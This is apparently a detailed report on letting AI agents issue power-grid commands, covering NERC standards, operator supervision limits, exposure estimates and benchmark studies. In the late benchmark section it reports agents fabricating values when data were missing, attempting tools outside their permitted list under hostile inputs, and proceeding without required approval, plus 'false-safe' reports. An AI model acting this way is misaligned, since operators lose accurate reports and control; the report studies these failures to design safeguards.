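NERC gave attacks on AI tools the same impact score as weak security at low-impact sites, 3.33 out of 5, but a much lower likelihood score, 2.25 against 3.75. The likelihood score depends partly on whether similar attacks have happened before, so a technology that few grid companies yet use for control will tend to score low. The ranking is therefore better evidence about past attacks than about what will happen as agents spread.

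The AI risk in the Roadmap is an attack through poisoned training data. In NERC's example, the data causes an autonomous system to keep adjusting transformers back and forth until customers lose power. The example does not cover an agent that makes a bad decision without any attacker. NERC considered 16 kinds of security control but matched only one, better incident response plans, to this risk. It did not match change management or supplier controls, although poisoned data could well arrive through an update or a supplier.

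None of the Roadmap's recommendations is specifically about AI. But cloud compromise ranks sixth, and NERC recommends raising its cloud project from medium to high priority. The Roadmap names AI as one of the areas where companies are adopting cloud systems, so the cloud project may affect AI agents more than anything NERC has proposed specifically about AI.

### An authorised agent can still give a bad order

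Suppose the company in the battery example has followed every CIP requirement. It has screened the staff who administer the agent, protected the server, limited the connection and recorded the software version. The agent then reads an outdated measurement and orders the battery to charge when no line is at risk. Nobody has broken in or altered the software, and the company may have no CIP violation to report.

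The CIP standards mainly deal with who can access the grid's controls and whether anyone has tampered with them. They include almost no checks on whether an authorised system's command is sound. That is left to the operating standards, which require the company to keep the grid within its limits but usually don't specify how it should check a program's decisions.

The incident rules have the same focus. NERC defines a Cyber Security Incident as "a malicious act or suspicious event" that compromises or disrupts protected systems, or attempts to. Staff might treat an unexplained order as suspicious, but once they traced it to the agent's own mistake, the event would probably no longer meet the definition, and the company might have no duty to report it under CIP-008.

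Network monitoring comes closest to examining behaviour. *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, by Dragos, which sells industrial security software, describes an expanded standard for monitoring traffic inside protected networks. Such monitoring could flag an agent that contacts a plant it has never commanded before. It would be much less likely to flag a bad order sent to the usual battery over the usual link, because the traffic would look normal.

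Security still matters, because an attacker who can alter the agent's measurements or its model can make it issue bad commands, and a firewall can keep a faulty agent from reaching most equipment. But a regulator who relied on CIP compliance alone would know only that the right software had sent a command, not whether anyone had tested how well that software chooses commands.

### Do strict access rules keep agents out anyway?

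A defender of the current rules can reply that few agents will be in a position to issue a bad command. Many of the most capable models run in their vendors' data centres, and the CIP standards make it hard to connect these models to important control systems. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* says that grid companies make little use of the cloud for operational systems, and that some of that use involves systems the CIP rules don't cover. Audits and penalties also give companies reason to be careful.

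This describes today's cloud-hosted agents at high- and medium-impact sites well. It also fits North American control rooms, where most known AI is still advisory.

The protection is weaker when a company installs a model on its own server inside the protected network. This avoids the cloud problem, and the company already knows how to meet the remaining CIP requirements. Protection is also weaker for systems outside medium- and high-impact coverage. NERC's Roadmap finds that these now include most of the technology used to operate the grid, and small resources under third-party control may face no CIP requirements.

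The barrier is also largely accidental. The existing standards were written with equipment on a company's own premises in mind, without any decision about whether software should choose commands. NERC is now working to make cloud services easier to use, for good reasons that include better security tools and backup capacity. If the 100-series succeeds, it will remove much of the barrier between cloud-hosted agents and grid controls. Unless NERC adds a test of the agent's decisions before then, a vendor's model could control a breaker in compliance with the standards after a review of little more than its security.

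## Whether people can supervise commands at machine rate

The cyber security standards place few checks on an agent's decisions, so the operator in the control room may be the only person able to stop a bad command. PER-003 may require a certified operator to supervise the agent, but it does not specify how closely. Whether an operator can supervise it effectively depends on how fast the grid reacts, how many commands the agent sends, and how well people check a machine's work.

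### The grid's clocks

The table compares the speed of the automatic controls with the deadlines in the reliability standards. Most of the figures for the controls come from NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training reference. The last column assumes that a trained operator needs about 30 seconds to check a simple command.

| Process or rule | Time | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
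| Relay disconnects a short circuit | Fraction of a second | Only watch |
| Low-frequency relays disconnect customers | Fractions of a second to seconds | Only watch |
| Governors and other first responses steady the frequency | Up to about 60 seconds | Only watch |
| Automatic generation control restores the balance | New data every 2 to 6 seconds, with results in 1 to 10 minutes | Watch, and take over if it fails |
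| Market dispatch sends new targets | About every 5 minutes | Approve a set of targets, but not each one |
| Recovery from a sudden loss of generation (BAL-002) | 15 minutes | Decide, or approve a proposal |
| Limit on a lasting imbalance (BAL-001) | 30 consecutive minutes | Decide, or approve a proposal |
| Breach of the most serious operating limits (TOP-001) | At most 30 minutes | Decide, or approve a proposal |
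| Assessment of present and potential conditions (TOP-001) | At least every 30 minutes | Review the result and decide |

NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* sets the 15-minute rule. After a sudden loss of generation large enough to be reportable, the balancing authority must return its area control error to zero within 15 minutes, or to its earlier value if the area was already short of power. NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* sets the 30-minute rule for imbalances. An agent could cause a large imbalance for 29 minutes without the company breaching that rule, although the imbalance would still count towards a separate 12-month average.

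These deadlines leave more time for human approval than the four-second battery order might suggest. Operators have half an hour after a failure, and a 30-second check of the order would have used less than 2 percent of that time.

An agent can also send commands faster than it receives new data. Most control systems collect measurements from the grid every two to six seconds, and NERC notes that the readings are slightly out of sync. If new data arrives every six seconds and the agent sends a command every four, it will sometimes base two commands on the same reading, and the second may repeat a correction the first already made.

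### How many commands one person can check

An agent that sent a command to each of 200 batteries every five minutes would issue 2,400 commands an hour. An operator who needs 30 seconds to check a command could check 120 an hour, or 5 percent of them. To check them all, a single operator would have 1.5 seconds per command, or the work would take 20 operators with no other duties.

One person could fully supervise a much smaller or slower system. At 30 seconds per command, the operator could keep up with ten batteries on a five-minute cycle, or with all 200 if the agent reset each one every 100 minutes. Both figures assume that the operator does nothing else, so a realistic system would have to be smaller or slower still.

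The operator could instead approve all 200 settings as one plan. Five minutes is long enough to review the plan's total effect on supply and the line it would load most heavily. But the operator cannot calculate these by hand, so another program has to. The approval is then only as reliable as that program, which should use different data and assumptions from the agent's so that it can catch the agent's mistakes.

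Operators could also spot-check commands, which works better for frequent errors than for rare ones. If 1 percent of commands are wrong, the agent sends 24 bad commands an hour, and an operator checking 5 percent at random will see about one of them. If 10 percent are wrong, the same operator, who makes ten checks every five minutes, has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing a bad command within five minutes and about a 96 percent chance within 15. The operator must still recognise the command as bad, and the agent's unchecked commands will take effect in the meantime.

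Commercial and technical pressure will tend to reduce human checking. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) calls human decision-making the main bottleneck now that computers can analyse the grid so quickly. The AI agent it describes runs many grid simulations in parallel for planning studies, where a slow reviewer only delays a result. A company that applied the same reasoning to live control would remove a safeguard.

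### How much a faulty agent can do before someone stops it

If nobody can check every command in advance, the harm depends on how long a fault continues. A simple formula estimates the exposure, meaning the total error that builds up before the commands stop:

E = s × f × (d + h)

Here, s is the size of each wrong command in megawatts, f is the number of commands per second, d is the time in seconds before someone detects the fault, and h is the time it then takes to halt the agent.

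Suppose each wrong command moves 20 MW and the agent sends one every 10 seconds. The operator takes 240 seconds to notice and another 60 to stop the agent. The agent sends 30 wrong commands in those five minutes, so E = 20 × 0.1 × 300 = 600 MW, which is four times the original battery order.

To keep E to 300 MW, the company could slow the agent to one command every 20 seconds, halve the size of each command to 10 MW, or cut the detection time from 240 seconds to 90. Faster detection alone could not bring E below 120 MW, because halting the agent would still take 60 seconds.

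Small commands can add up to the same kind of error. If the agent with 200 batteries moves each one 2 MW in the wrong direction, the error totals 400 MW in a single five-minute cycle, yet no individual change would look alarming on an operator's screen.

The formula assumes that every command is wrong, that all the errors push in the same direction, and that no other control corrects them. It describes a bad case, such as an agent that keeps responding to a failed sensor. If each 20 MW error were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, 30 of them would typically leave a net error of about 20 × √30, or 110 MW. The equipment's range also limits the error, so an agent that controls only the 150 MW battery can be wrong by at most 300 MW, the difference between full discharge and full charge.

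Automatic generation control would correct some of the imbalance if other generators had enough spare capacity, but it would not necessarily relieve an overloaded line. The estimate is therefore more pessimistic for the balance of supply and demand than for the load on a particular line.

BAL-001 provides a way to judge how serious 600 MW would be. Take the balancing authority from the earlier example, whose frequency response setting B is −50 MW per 0.1 hertz, and place it in the Eastern interconnection. When frequency is low, the limit on its area control error is:

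limit = 10B × 0.054² ÷ (frequency shortfall in hertz)

The original 150 MW order lowered frequency by 0.006 hertz, which gives a limit on area control error of −243 MW. The error was −150 MW, so the balancing authority stayed within its limit. An error of 600 MW would lower frequency by about 0.024 hertz and tighten the limit to −61 MW, so the error would be nearly ten times the limit. The balancing authority would have 30 minutes to correct it before breaching the standard, but it would affect other companies on the interconnection at once.

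Halting the agent only stops the error from growing. The operator still has to find out which commands were wrong and reverse them, and reversing 600 MW too quickly could cause a second disturbance.

### What studies of operators have found

The detection time in the formula depends on human attention, which automation can weaken. Automation bias can lead operators to approve proposals out of habit. Operators can also lose situational awareness, meaning their understanding of what the system is doing and what may happen next. If too many alarms arrive together, they may miss an important one.

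*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them problems in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they had little reason to check the AI's advice.

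Studies that gave specialists a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none were of this kind. This is encouraging for control rooms, where trained operators work on problems they understand and are responsible for the results. But according to the survey, most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions, which are harder to check. To judge the battery order, the operator has to predict what would happen to one line if another failed.

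The experiment closest to a control room comes from the chemical industry. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, put 47 people in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had on-screen procedures, and the other also had an AI system that predicted failures, identified their causes and recommended control settings. Each person worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes.

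The participants with the AI reacted faster, recovered from alarms sooner and followed the correct procedure more accurately. They also reported a lighter task load. But they had lower situational awareness and lower overall performance, which Abbas and colleagues describe as how correctly they stabilised the whole system. The plant ended up in a safe state nearly as often in one group as in the other. Eye-tracking showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedures.

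The paper's abstract reports an increase in situational awareness, but the paper's comparison of the two groups shows a decrease. The paper also defines overall performance inconsistently. One definition bases the score on recovery time, which was better with the AI, so it is unclear why the score was worse. Within the AI group, people who followed the advice more closely tended to have higher situational awareness, which suggests that the system affected people differently.

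The third scenario included an overflow of alarms. Participants tried to cool part of the plant, found that this did not work, and then had to manage the reactor's temperature while a colleague made repairs on site. Those with the AI had difficulty recovering the plant and following the AI's recommended settings precisely. This limited evidence suggests that advice may be hardest to use when alarms are most frequent. A control room receiving the 1,000 alarms an hour that Kroposki's tools are meant to handle could face the same problem.

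The experiment did not test whether people catch bad advice, because the AI's recommendations were, by design, the best available. It was also too short to show whether operators would stop checking after months of sound proposals. A utility would need to test both before relying on its operators to detect a faulty agent, since a grid control room differs from a chemical plant and the agent would be acting rather than only advising.

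Decision support can still improve people's work. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25 percent. The students still chose the procedure themselves, so they had to stay engaged with the problem.

Lower situational awareness could increase the exposure from a faulty agent. If an inattentive operator took 480 seconds to notice the fault instead of 240, E would rise from 600 MW to 1,080 MW. The company would have to allow for that in its calculation, and it would do better to measure detection times in a simulator than to assume them.

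### Three ways to supervise an agent

A company can have operators approve each command, have them step in when something looks wrong, or set limits before the agent starts work. The table compares these methods for a single operator.

| | Approve each command | Supervise by exception | Set limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main task** | Check every proposal | Respond to alerts and halt the agent | Write, test and review the limits |
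| **Workable rate** | Up to 120 commands an hour at 30 seconds each | Higher, but exposure grows with the rate | Not restricted by the operator's reading speed |
| **Main protection** | The quality of each check | Fast detection and a reliable stop | Software that blocks commands outside the limits |
| **Likely failure** | Habitual approval or a long queue | A missed or late alert | Limits that do not suit the conditions |

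**Approving each command** suits large or unusual actions that can wait. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a control-room tool that gives operators several plans for relieving congested lines. GridOptions works only in a mode that leaves the operator in full control. Operators have to compare the plans to choose one, which is harder to do by habit than pressing "yes".

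Of the three methods, only approval lets a person stop a bad command before it takes effect. It also gives the command the clearest standing under the operating standards. Both advantages disappear if the operator has only 1.5 seconds to read each proposal.

In supervision by exception, the agent acts on its own and the operator watches for signs of trouble. Alerts should not depend on the agent's own data, because if a failed sensor gives the agent false readings, an alarm based on the same sensor will show nothing wrong. A separate program could compare the agent's commands with measurements from other parts of the grid.

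The stop control also needs testing, because agents do not always stop immediately. The planning agent in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* lets operators redirect or pause a search without restarting it, but a pause takes effect only between rounds of work. The delay is harmless in a simulation, but a live system with the same design would still send any commands left in the current round, and the time this took would add to h. Blocking the agent's link to the equipment directly would be faster.

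The operator must also understand the situation well enough to take over. After watching the agent work without trouble for hours, an operator may know that an alert has sounded but not why the agent chose its last ten commands. A short log of recent actions and their reasons would help if the control system records the actions itself instead of relying on the agent's account.

With an operating envelope, people make most of the judgements in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. Suppose software blocks the agent once it has changed the batteries' total output by 300 MW within an hour. An agent that sends wrong commands of 20 MW every 10 seconds would reach the limit after 15 commands, or about two and a half minutes. The error could not grow any further during that hour, even if the operator took 40 minutes to notice.

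An economic simulation from RAND, a policy research organisation, provides some support for limits. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) models power producers and companies that manage customers' demand, each trying to improve its own result. Some of these operators have AI that lets them decide faster, decide more reliably, or consider more options and information.

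Only the last advantage kept the system from reaching its best overall result, and only when many operators had it. Faster decisions alone did not have this effect. Operators without AI slowed the spread of poor decisions, and restricting the AI's options appeared to help. Tapia and colleagues call the findings suggestive because they come from one algorithm. The model also measures economic results and does not simulate an operator supervising an agent, so it supports limits on what an agent may do more than any particular way of supervising it.

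Abbas and colleagues built a similar limit into their chemical plant system. One model calculated an acceptable range for a control setting, and a second model, trained by trial and error, recommended an exact value. If the value fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range. A grid company could use the same check to block a command instead of hiding a recommendation.

A fixed limit can become unsafe when grid conditions change. A 300 MW allowance might be safe on a mild afternoon but dangerous during a storm, when several lines are out of service and there is little spare generation. Engineers could tie the allowance to current reserves and line loadings, but they would have to trust those measurements. The limits also need to cover total change over time, because a cap on each command doesn't stop the agent from sending many commands.

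Companies can combine the methods. For example, a company could apply limits to all 2,400 hourly commands, send alerts for unexpected results, and require human approval for the largest 2 percent. The operator would have 48 commands to approve each hour, which would take 24 minutes at 30 seconds each. That leaves time for other work, though a busy control room might still need a second person.

### When waiting for approval causes the harm

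Requiring approval is risky when a fault develops faster than a person can respond. In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, the grids collapsed in under 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

The problem was high voltage, which Spain's grid operator could lower by connecting shunt reactors. These devices absorb reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage but does no useful work. Staff switched them manually and had disconnected some earlier in the day because voltage was low during a series of oscillations.

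Voltage then rose quickly. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32 | About 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity is connected |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
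| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The separation came 24 seconds after the first of these generator losses. An operator who needed 30 seconds to check a command could not have approved even one in that time. ENTSO-E found that manual switching was too slow for staff to connect the remaining reactors in time. A rule requiring a person to approve each switching command would have caused the same delay even if software had found the right response immediately.

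This is a strong argument for automatic voltage control but a weaker one for AI agents. A conventional controller could connect a reactor when voltage crosses a set level, and engineers could test it like a relay. The trade publication Enlit reports that the investigation addressed automatic activation of such equipment. That remedy would be at level 3.

Faster switching might not have prevented the blackout either. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes it to several factors, including generators that disconnected and gaps in voltage control. pv magazine reports that operators could not see in real time how far generators were falling short of the reactive power the system needed. An AI agent without that measurement could not have seen the shortfall either. Spain and Portugal's automatic load shedding did operate, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because fast equipment helps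 only with the faults it was designed to handle.

Operators also had time for slower decisions, because significant voltage variations began at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse. An advisory system could have warned them that too little voltage control was available, and they could have approved changes long before the final seconds. The best use of an AI agent may have been to help operators prepare, while simple automatic controls handled the emergency.

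Other blackouts developed more slowly. Operators had an hour and a half in 2003, and human approval would have taken little of that time. But in 2011, the first two transformers disconnected within 40 seconds. A single rule for human approval would therefore work in only some of these events.

A queue of proposals can make approval too slow even when each decision is easy. If 60 proposals arrive together during a storm and each takes 30 seconds to decide, the operator needs half an hour to clear the queue, and by then even the longest deadline in TOP-001 may have passed. The software can put urgent proposals first, but the operator then depends on it to identify which ones are urgent.

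A company that requires approval must therefore decide what the agent does if nobody answers. For the original battery order, doing nothing is usually safer, because no line has failed and the operator has time to respond. If engineers have already studied a fast fault, the company can authorise a specific response within fixed limits and have the control system alert the operator as it happens. If the agent finds a fast-moving problem that nobody has studied, either acting or waiting could cause a blackout, and the operator may not have time to choose.

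## How AI agents perform when tested on grid tasks

A company that lets an agent issue commands before anyone can approve them has to decide in advance that the agent chooses well enough. Published tests offer some evidence on whether agents can run the right calculation, choose a safe action, and recognise when to stop and hand over to a person. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at another, and most tests so far concern calculation.

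All the tests used simulated grids. Researchers measure a simulated grid's size in buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

### Running the right calculation

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could find the worst pairs of simultaneous failures on a standard 39-bus research grid. Any two of 46 lines and transformers could fail together, giving 1,035 possible pairs, but an agent could simulate only 80 before reporting the 20 it considered worst. The main score was the share of the true worst 20 that the agent had both simulated and reported, averaged over eight patterns of demand and generation.

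| Method | Pairs simulated (average) | Share of the worst 20 found and reported |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ranking by line loading | 80 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% |
| Command-R | 19 | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% |

GPT-5.5 performed best of the four AI models, but it did much worse than a simple rule that picks the most heavily loaded lines. The agents had a tool that gave them the rule's ranking, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the rule by simulating the top 80 pairs in that ranking. GPT-5.5's score varied widely across the eight patterns, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

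The smaller models made procedural errors. Mistral-Nemo often stopped long before using its 80 simulations. Command-R found 13 percent of the worst cases but submitted a report in only one of eight runs. Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for a claim that a dangerous case is secure when no calculation supports it. In a control room, this error would leave the danger in place.

This test used a simplified grid model that left out voltage. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) used more detailed simulations of the seconds after a disturbance and ran each AI model ten times on each task. In one task, the agent had to repair the computer model of a solar plant by changing four control settings. It had five attempts to pass eight tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in nine.

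In the other task, the agent ranked ten short circuits on the 39-bus grid by severity, simulated the worst three and tried out remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed it every time, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in 90 percent of runs, and Haiku 4.5 in 70 percent. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, never completed it. Haiku and Qwen failed mainly because they could not operate the simulation software, not because they misjudged the faults. But agents' estimates before simulating were sometimes too optimistic. For one fault, the typical estimate from each of the five models other than Qwen was 15 to 36 percent below the true severity.

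Agents do better when the request leaves less for them to decide. *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models (GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3) on a 10,000-bus test grid. The agents simulated short circuits, in some sessions after adding a 100 MW load. In all 120 sessions, they issued the right commands and reproduced the results a person had obtained with the same software. The requests specified the bus, the timing of the short circuit and the voltage limits, so the agents did not have to work out what to study.

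The mistakes in that experiment were in the written reports. In two sessions, GLM-5.3 attributed one bus's voltage to another, so its report put the voltage drop from the new load at 2.6 percent of the normal level instead of 15.9 percent. Each number came from the simulation, so a check that only traced numbers to their source would have missed the error.

In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) connected agents to PSS®E, a commercial simulation package. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both completed representative planning studies, including a 10-second fault simulation on a Texas test grid. The researchers did not repeat the runs systematically, so the results do not give a success rate.

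*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers more kinds of work, with 41 types of task on networks of a few buses. A program recalculates each answer and gives zero to any that breaks a physical or operating limit. On newly generated cases, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.995 out of 1, and an agent from the software company Cursor scored 1.000. Four other widely available models scored between 0.44 and 0.93 on the public cases. Their errors included a fault current a thousand times too small and schedules that broke limits on stored energy.

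All three of Trashchenkov's main agents failed one public task, on scheduling storage, in the same way, although they used different models. A company that installs a second vendor's agent as a backup therefore cannot assume that the backup will catch the first agent's mistakes. *PowerBench* (2026) found that several leading models handled single devices reasonably well but struggled to analyse multiple devices together, often after they had retrieved the evidence they needed.

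### Choosing a safe action

Before language-model agents existed, researchers were already testing software that chooses grid actions. By 2020, entrants in the Learning to Run a Power Network contests were training controllers to reconfigure a simulated network. Trashchenkov calls this a mature setting for testing sequences of decisions, whereas the newer benchmark tests one decision at a time. A sequence is closer to control room work, because a poor early move can limit the operator's later options.

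The newer tests provide less evidence about how agents act on the grid than about how they analyze it. In the double-outage search by Mylonas and colleagues, agents could adjust generator output to make the grid safer, but none of the AI agents tried. A scripted program that made such adjustments reduced the average severity of the worst 20 cases by 7.7 percent.

The dynamic tests by Zhang and colleagues show why an agent needs to simulate the exact combination of actions it plans to take. The agents tested synchronous condensers, spinning machines that support voltage, as remedies for faults. The worst fault made the grid unstable, so it scored 1 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. The agents' simulations showed that a condenser at bus 26 reduced the score to 0.08, but adding another at bus 4 raised it to 0.93. Installing a condenser is a planning decision, so the test provides little evidence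 about how agents would perform when issuing real-time commands.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing control. Agents were given simulated grids with up to 29 simultaneous violations of voltage or line limits, or with sections cut off from supply. The grids were a 30-bus transmission network and two distribution networks of 14 and 69 buses. An agent could switch lines, place and operate batteries, or cut customers' demand. It tried each plan on a copy of the grid and reversed any that did not improve conditions.

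GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash cleared every violation in all scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 63 percent of them and GPT-4.1 nano in 44 percent. GPT-4.1 nano rarely cut demand, which may explain some of its failures.

The perfect scores do not show that these models could run a control room. In the test, the agents could add batteries at new locations, which no operator can do in an emergency. They could also undo a failed plan completely, whereas a real command may trip equipment before anyone can reverse it. The study is good evidence that a language model can find a workable remedy. It does not show that the remedy is better than one from conventional optimisation software, because it compared AI models only with one another and left that comparison for later.

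A remedy can also pass one safety check and fail another. The lowest-cost operating state in the study by Tsybina and colleagues left 25 buses close to the upper voltage limit. It passed the check for steady operation, but after simulated faults, 32 to 67 buses ended slightly above the limit.

### Recognising when to stop and hand over

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer services, treats stopping and escalating to a person as decisions in their own right. More data can make an agent more certain but does not expand its permissions. Grid tests seldom directly score an agent's decisions to stop or escalate.

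The most relevant results come from Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*. They built an assistant for transmission control rooms and tested it on a 35-bus model of the Greek network. An AI model chooses which analysis to run, while separate software checks each request, limits the number of steps and holds certain actions for approval. The 118 test tasks included ordinary questions and cases with missing data, failed services or hostile inputs.

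The main model, Mistral-Nemo, attempted each task five times, for 590 runs, and completed 93.7 percent of them. In the 310 runs where its choice of tool and inputs was scored, it chose correctly 96.5 percent of the time. Of its 11 wrong choices, five used the wrong data source, three the wrong hour, two the wrong day and one the wrong number of records. Even ordinary mistakes like these could matter if the result fed into a command, because a line that is overloaded at six o'clock may have been lightly loaded at five.

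Many of the agent's refusals to answer came from the surrounding software, which replaced the model's answer with a warning when fewer than half of the expected measurements were present. Without that software, the model made up values in all 30 runs with missing data.

The study also adds to the evidence from 2026 that agents can exceed their instructions or permissions. Under hostile inputs, the model tried 15 times to use a tool outside its permitted list, and without the approval check it went ahead in all 45 runs that required approval. Trashchenkov guarded against a similar risk by keeping the answers out of the agents' reach, because an agent can disobey a written instruction not to look at them.

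The actions that needed approval were simulations and forecasts, not commands to equipment, and the test program approved them itself. In three of 60 runs, the agent proposed studying one line when the request named two. Only a person who compared the proposal with the request could have caught the mismatch, and the study did not test whether an operator would.

These studies also do not show whether an agent controlling equipment would hand control to a person early enough. A useful test would include situations in which experienced operators agree that a person should take over. It would count missed and needless handovers and measure how much time each handover left the operator to act. Needless handovers matter because they take up the operator's time.

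### What a simulated result leaves out

The double-outage search gave agents correct data, but sensors in a real grid fail and equipment records go out of date. A separate program that checks the agent's commands may not help if it uses the same data. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that an agent and its checker can then agree on an unsafe action.

Rare events are hard to represent in a test because its designers can include only the situations they think of. The screening task in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* used ten short circuits, while a real storm can combine faults with planned outages and equipment that does not work as its owner expects. Replaying a past blackout helps only if the grid model can reproduce it, and the standard models at first could not reproduce the 2011 blackout.

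Simulations also tend to leave out other companies' decisions. In the battery example, the balancing authority might order the battery to resume discharging, or the battery's owner might refuse the agent's order. A neighbouring company's agent might also respond to the same overload at the same moment, and the two responses could together overcorrect even if each would be sensible alone.

Finally, a score applies to one version of a model and the software around it. Zhang and colleagues warn that an update to a vendor-hosted model can change an agent's actions even when the task stays the same. In Trashchenkov's tests, GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in one agent program and 0.44 in another. Etingov and Biswas note that running a model locally keeps its version stable, though local models may reason less well. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested, so a low score for GPT-5.5 may not apply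 to its successors.

### What a success rate means at volume

Suppose an agent's commands are correct 99.9 percent of the time. For the earlier agent with 200 batteries, which sends 2,400 commands an hour, the expected number of wrong ones is:

2,400 × (1 − 0.999) = 2.4 an hour

That is about 58 a day. If an independent checker caught 95 percent of them, about one would still get through every eight hours.

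The timing of the errors matters as much as their number. If each of the 58 wrong commands moves 2 MW, other controls can probably absorb them when they are spread through the day. But if a failed sensor causes all 58 in one five-minute cycle and in the same direction, the combined error is 116 MW. The exposure formula describes this second pattern, which an average success rate doesn't show.

Showing that an agent is 99.9 percent reliable also takes many tests. If an agent passes all of n independent tests, the lowest true success rate consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is 0.05^(1/n). Mylonas and colleagues use this formula for the safety rules in their control-room assistant. The table applies it to commands.

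| Tests passed without a failure | Lowest success rate consistent with the result | Possible wrong commands per hour at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% | 621 |
| 120 | 97.5% | 59 |
| 590 | 99.5% | 12 |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 2.4 |

A perfect score in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* is based on ten runs, and the *AgentiGrid* result is based on 120 sessions across four models. Neither study was designed to prove reliability at high volume, and neither included enough tests to do so.

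The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble live operation. An agent sending 2,400 commands an hour would complete 2,995 in about 75 minutes, which could all fall on one mild afternoon. A reviewer should therefore ask how many different grid conditions the tests covered, as well as how many commands.

### What to request before granting authority

A reviewer should require more evidence when a person does less checking before a command takes effect. The table lists the evidence needed at each of the four levels of authority, and each level also needs the evidence in the rows above it.

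| Level | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| 1: Advises | Results on the company's own grid and past events, including dangers the system missed, and a comparison with the conventional tool |
| 2: Proposes commands | Trials in which operators receive some wrong proposals, and proof that each proposal displays the source and time of its data |
| 3: Acts inside preset limits | Proof that the limits block forbidden commands, a long trial in monitoring mode, enough varied tests to support the claimed error rate, and a tested stop and fallback |
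| 4: Acts on conditions it judges for itself | Tests on situations the developer has not seen, scores for handing over in time, and simulations in which other companies and agents respond |

For level 1, comparing the agent with a conventional tool matters because even a capable model can perform worse than a simple rule, as GPT-5.5 did in the double-outage search. The reviewer should see the failed runs as well as the average score, since one missed overload may matter more than many small errors in a report.

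At level 3, a reviewer can test the limits without relying on the AI model. Engineers can replace the model with a program that sends random and deliberately dangerous commands, then confirm that the control system blocks every forbidden one. The control-room study by Mylonas and colleagues supports this approach: its four safety rules held in all 1,416 runs across four AI models, even though the models' task success ranged from 89.8 to 94.1 percent. The checks took only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, so the delay is a weak reason to omit them.

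Picault and Goubet plan to evaluate RTE's system in three layers: the tools without an AI model, the agent's complete workflow, and its use by staff. With separate results for each layer, a reviewer could tell whether a failure came from the simulation software, the agent's choices or the way people used it.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers should define the conditions in which an agent may operate. The agent should detect when it has left those conditions and switch to a safe fallback. For the battery agent, engineers could test this by feeding it outdated measurements or unexpectedly taking a line out of service, then checking that it stops sending orders. They should keep tamper-evident logs so that a reviewer can reconstruct each test.

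The company should record the exact model version, instructions, tools and surrounding software used to produce each result, and repeat the tests when any of these changes. Some test cases should stay secret from the developer. Trashchenkov's benchmark does this by generating new cases from a private number, which lets outsiders inspect the method without learning the answers.

The published tests do not yet provide the evidence that level 4 requires. The reviewer of a level 4 application could instead grant level 3 authority for the conditions the company has tested and require the agent to hand over control in all others.

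## Who answers for a wrong command

Even an agent that has passed its tests can send a wrong command. Suppose the agent in the battery example works from an outdated measurement and orders the 150 MW battery to charge when no line is at risk. Automatic generation control raises output at other plants to make up the lost power, and part of that output flows over a third line. That line overloads, its relay disconnects it after four minutes, and customers using 250 MW lose power for two hours.

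### From the outage to the penalty

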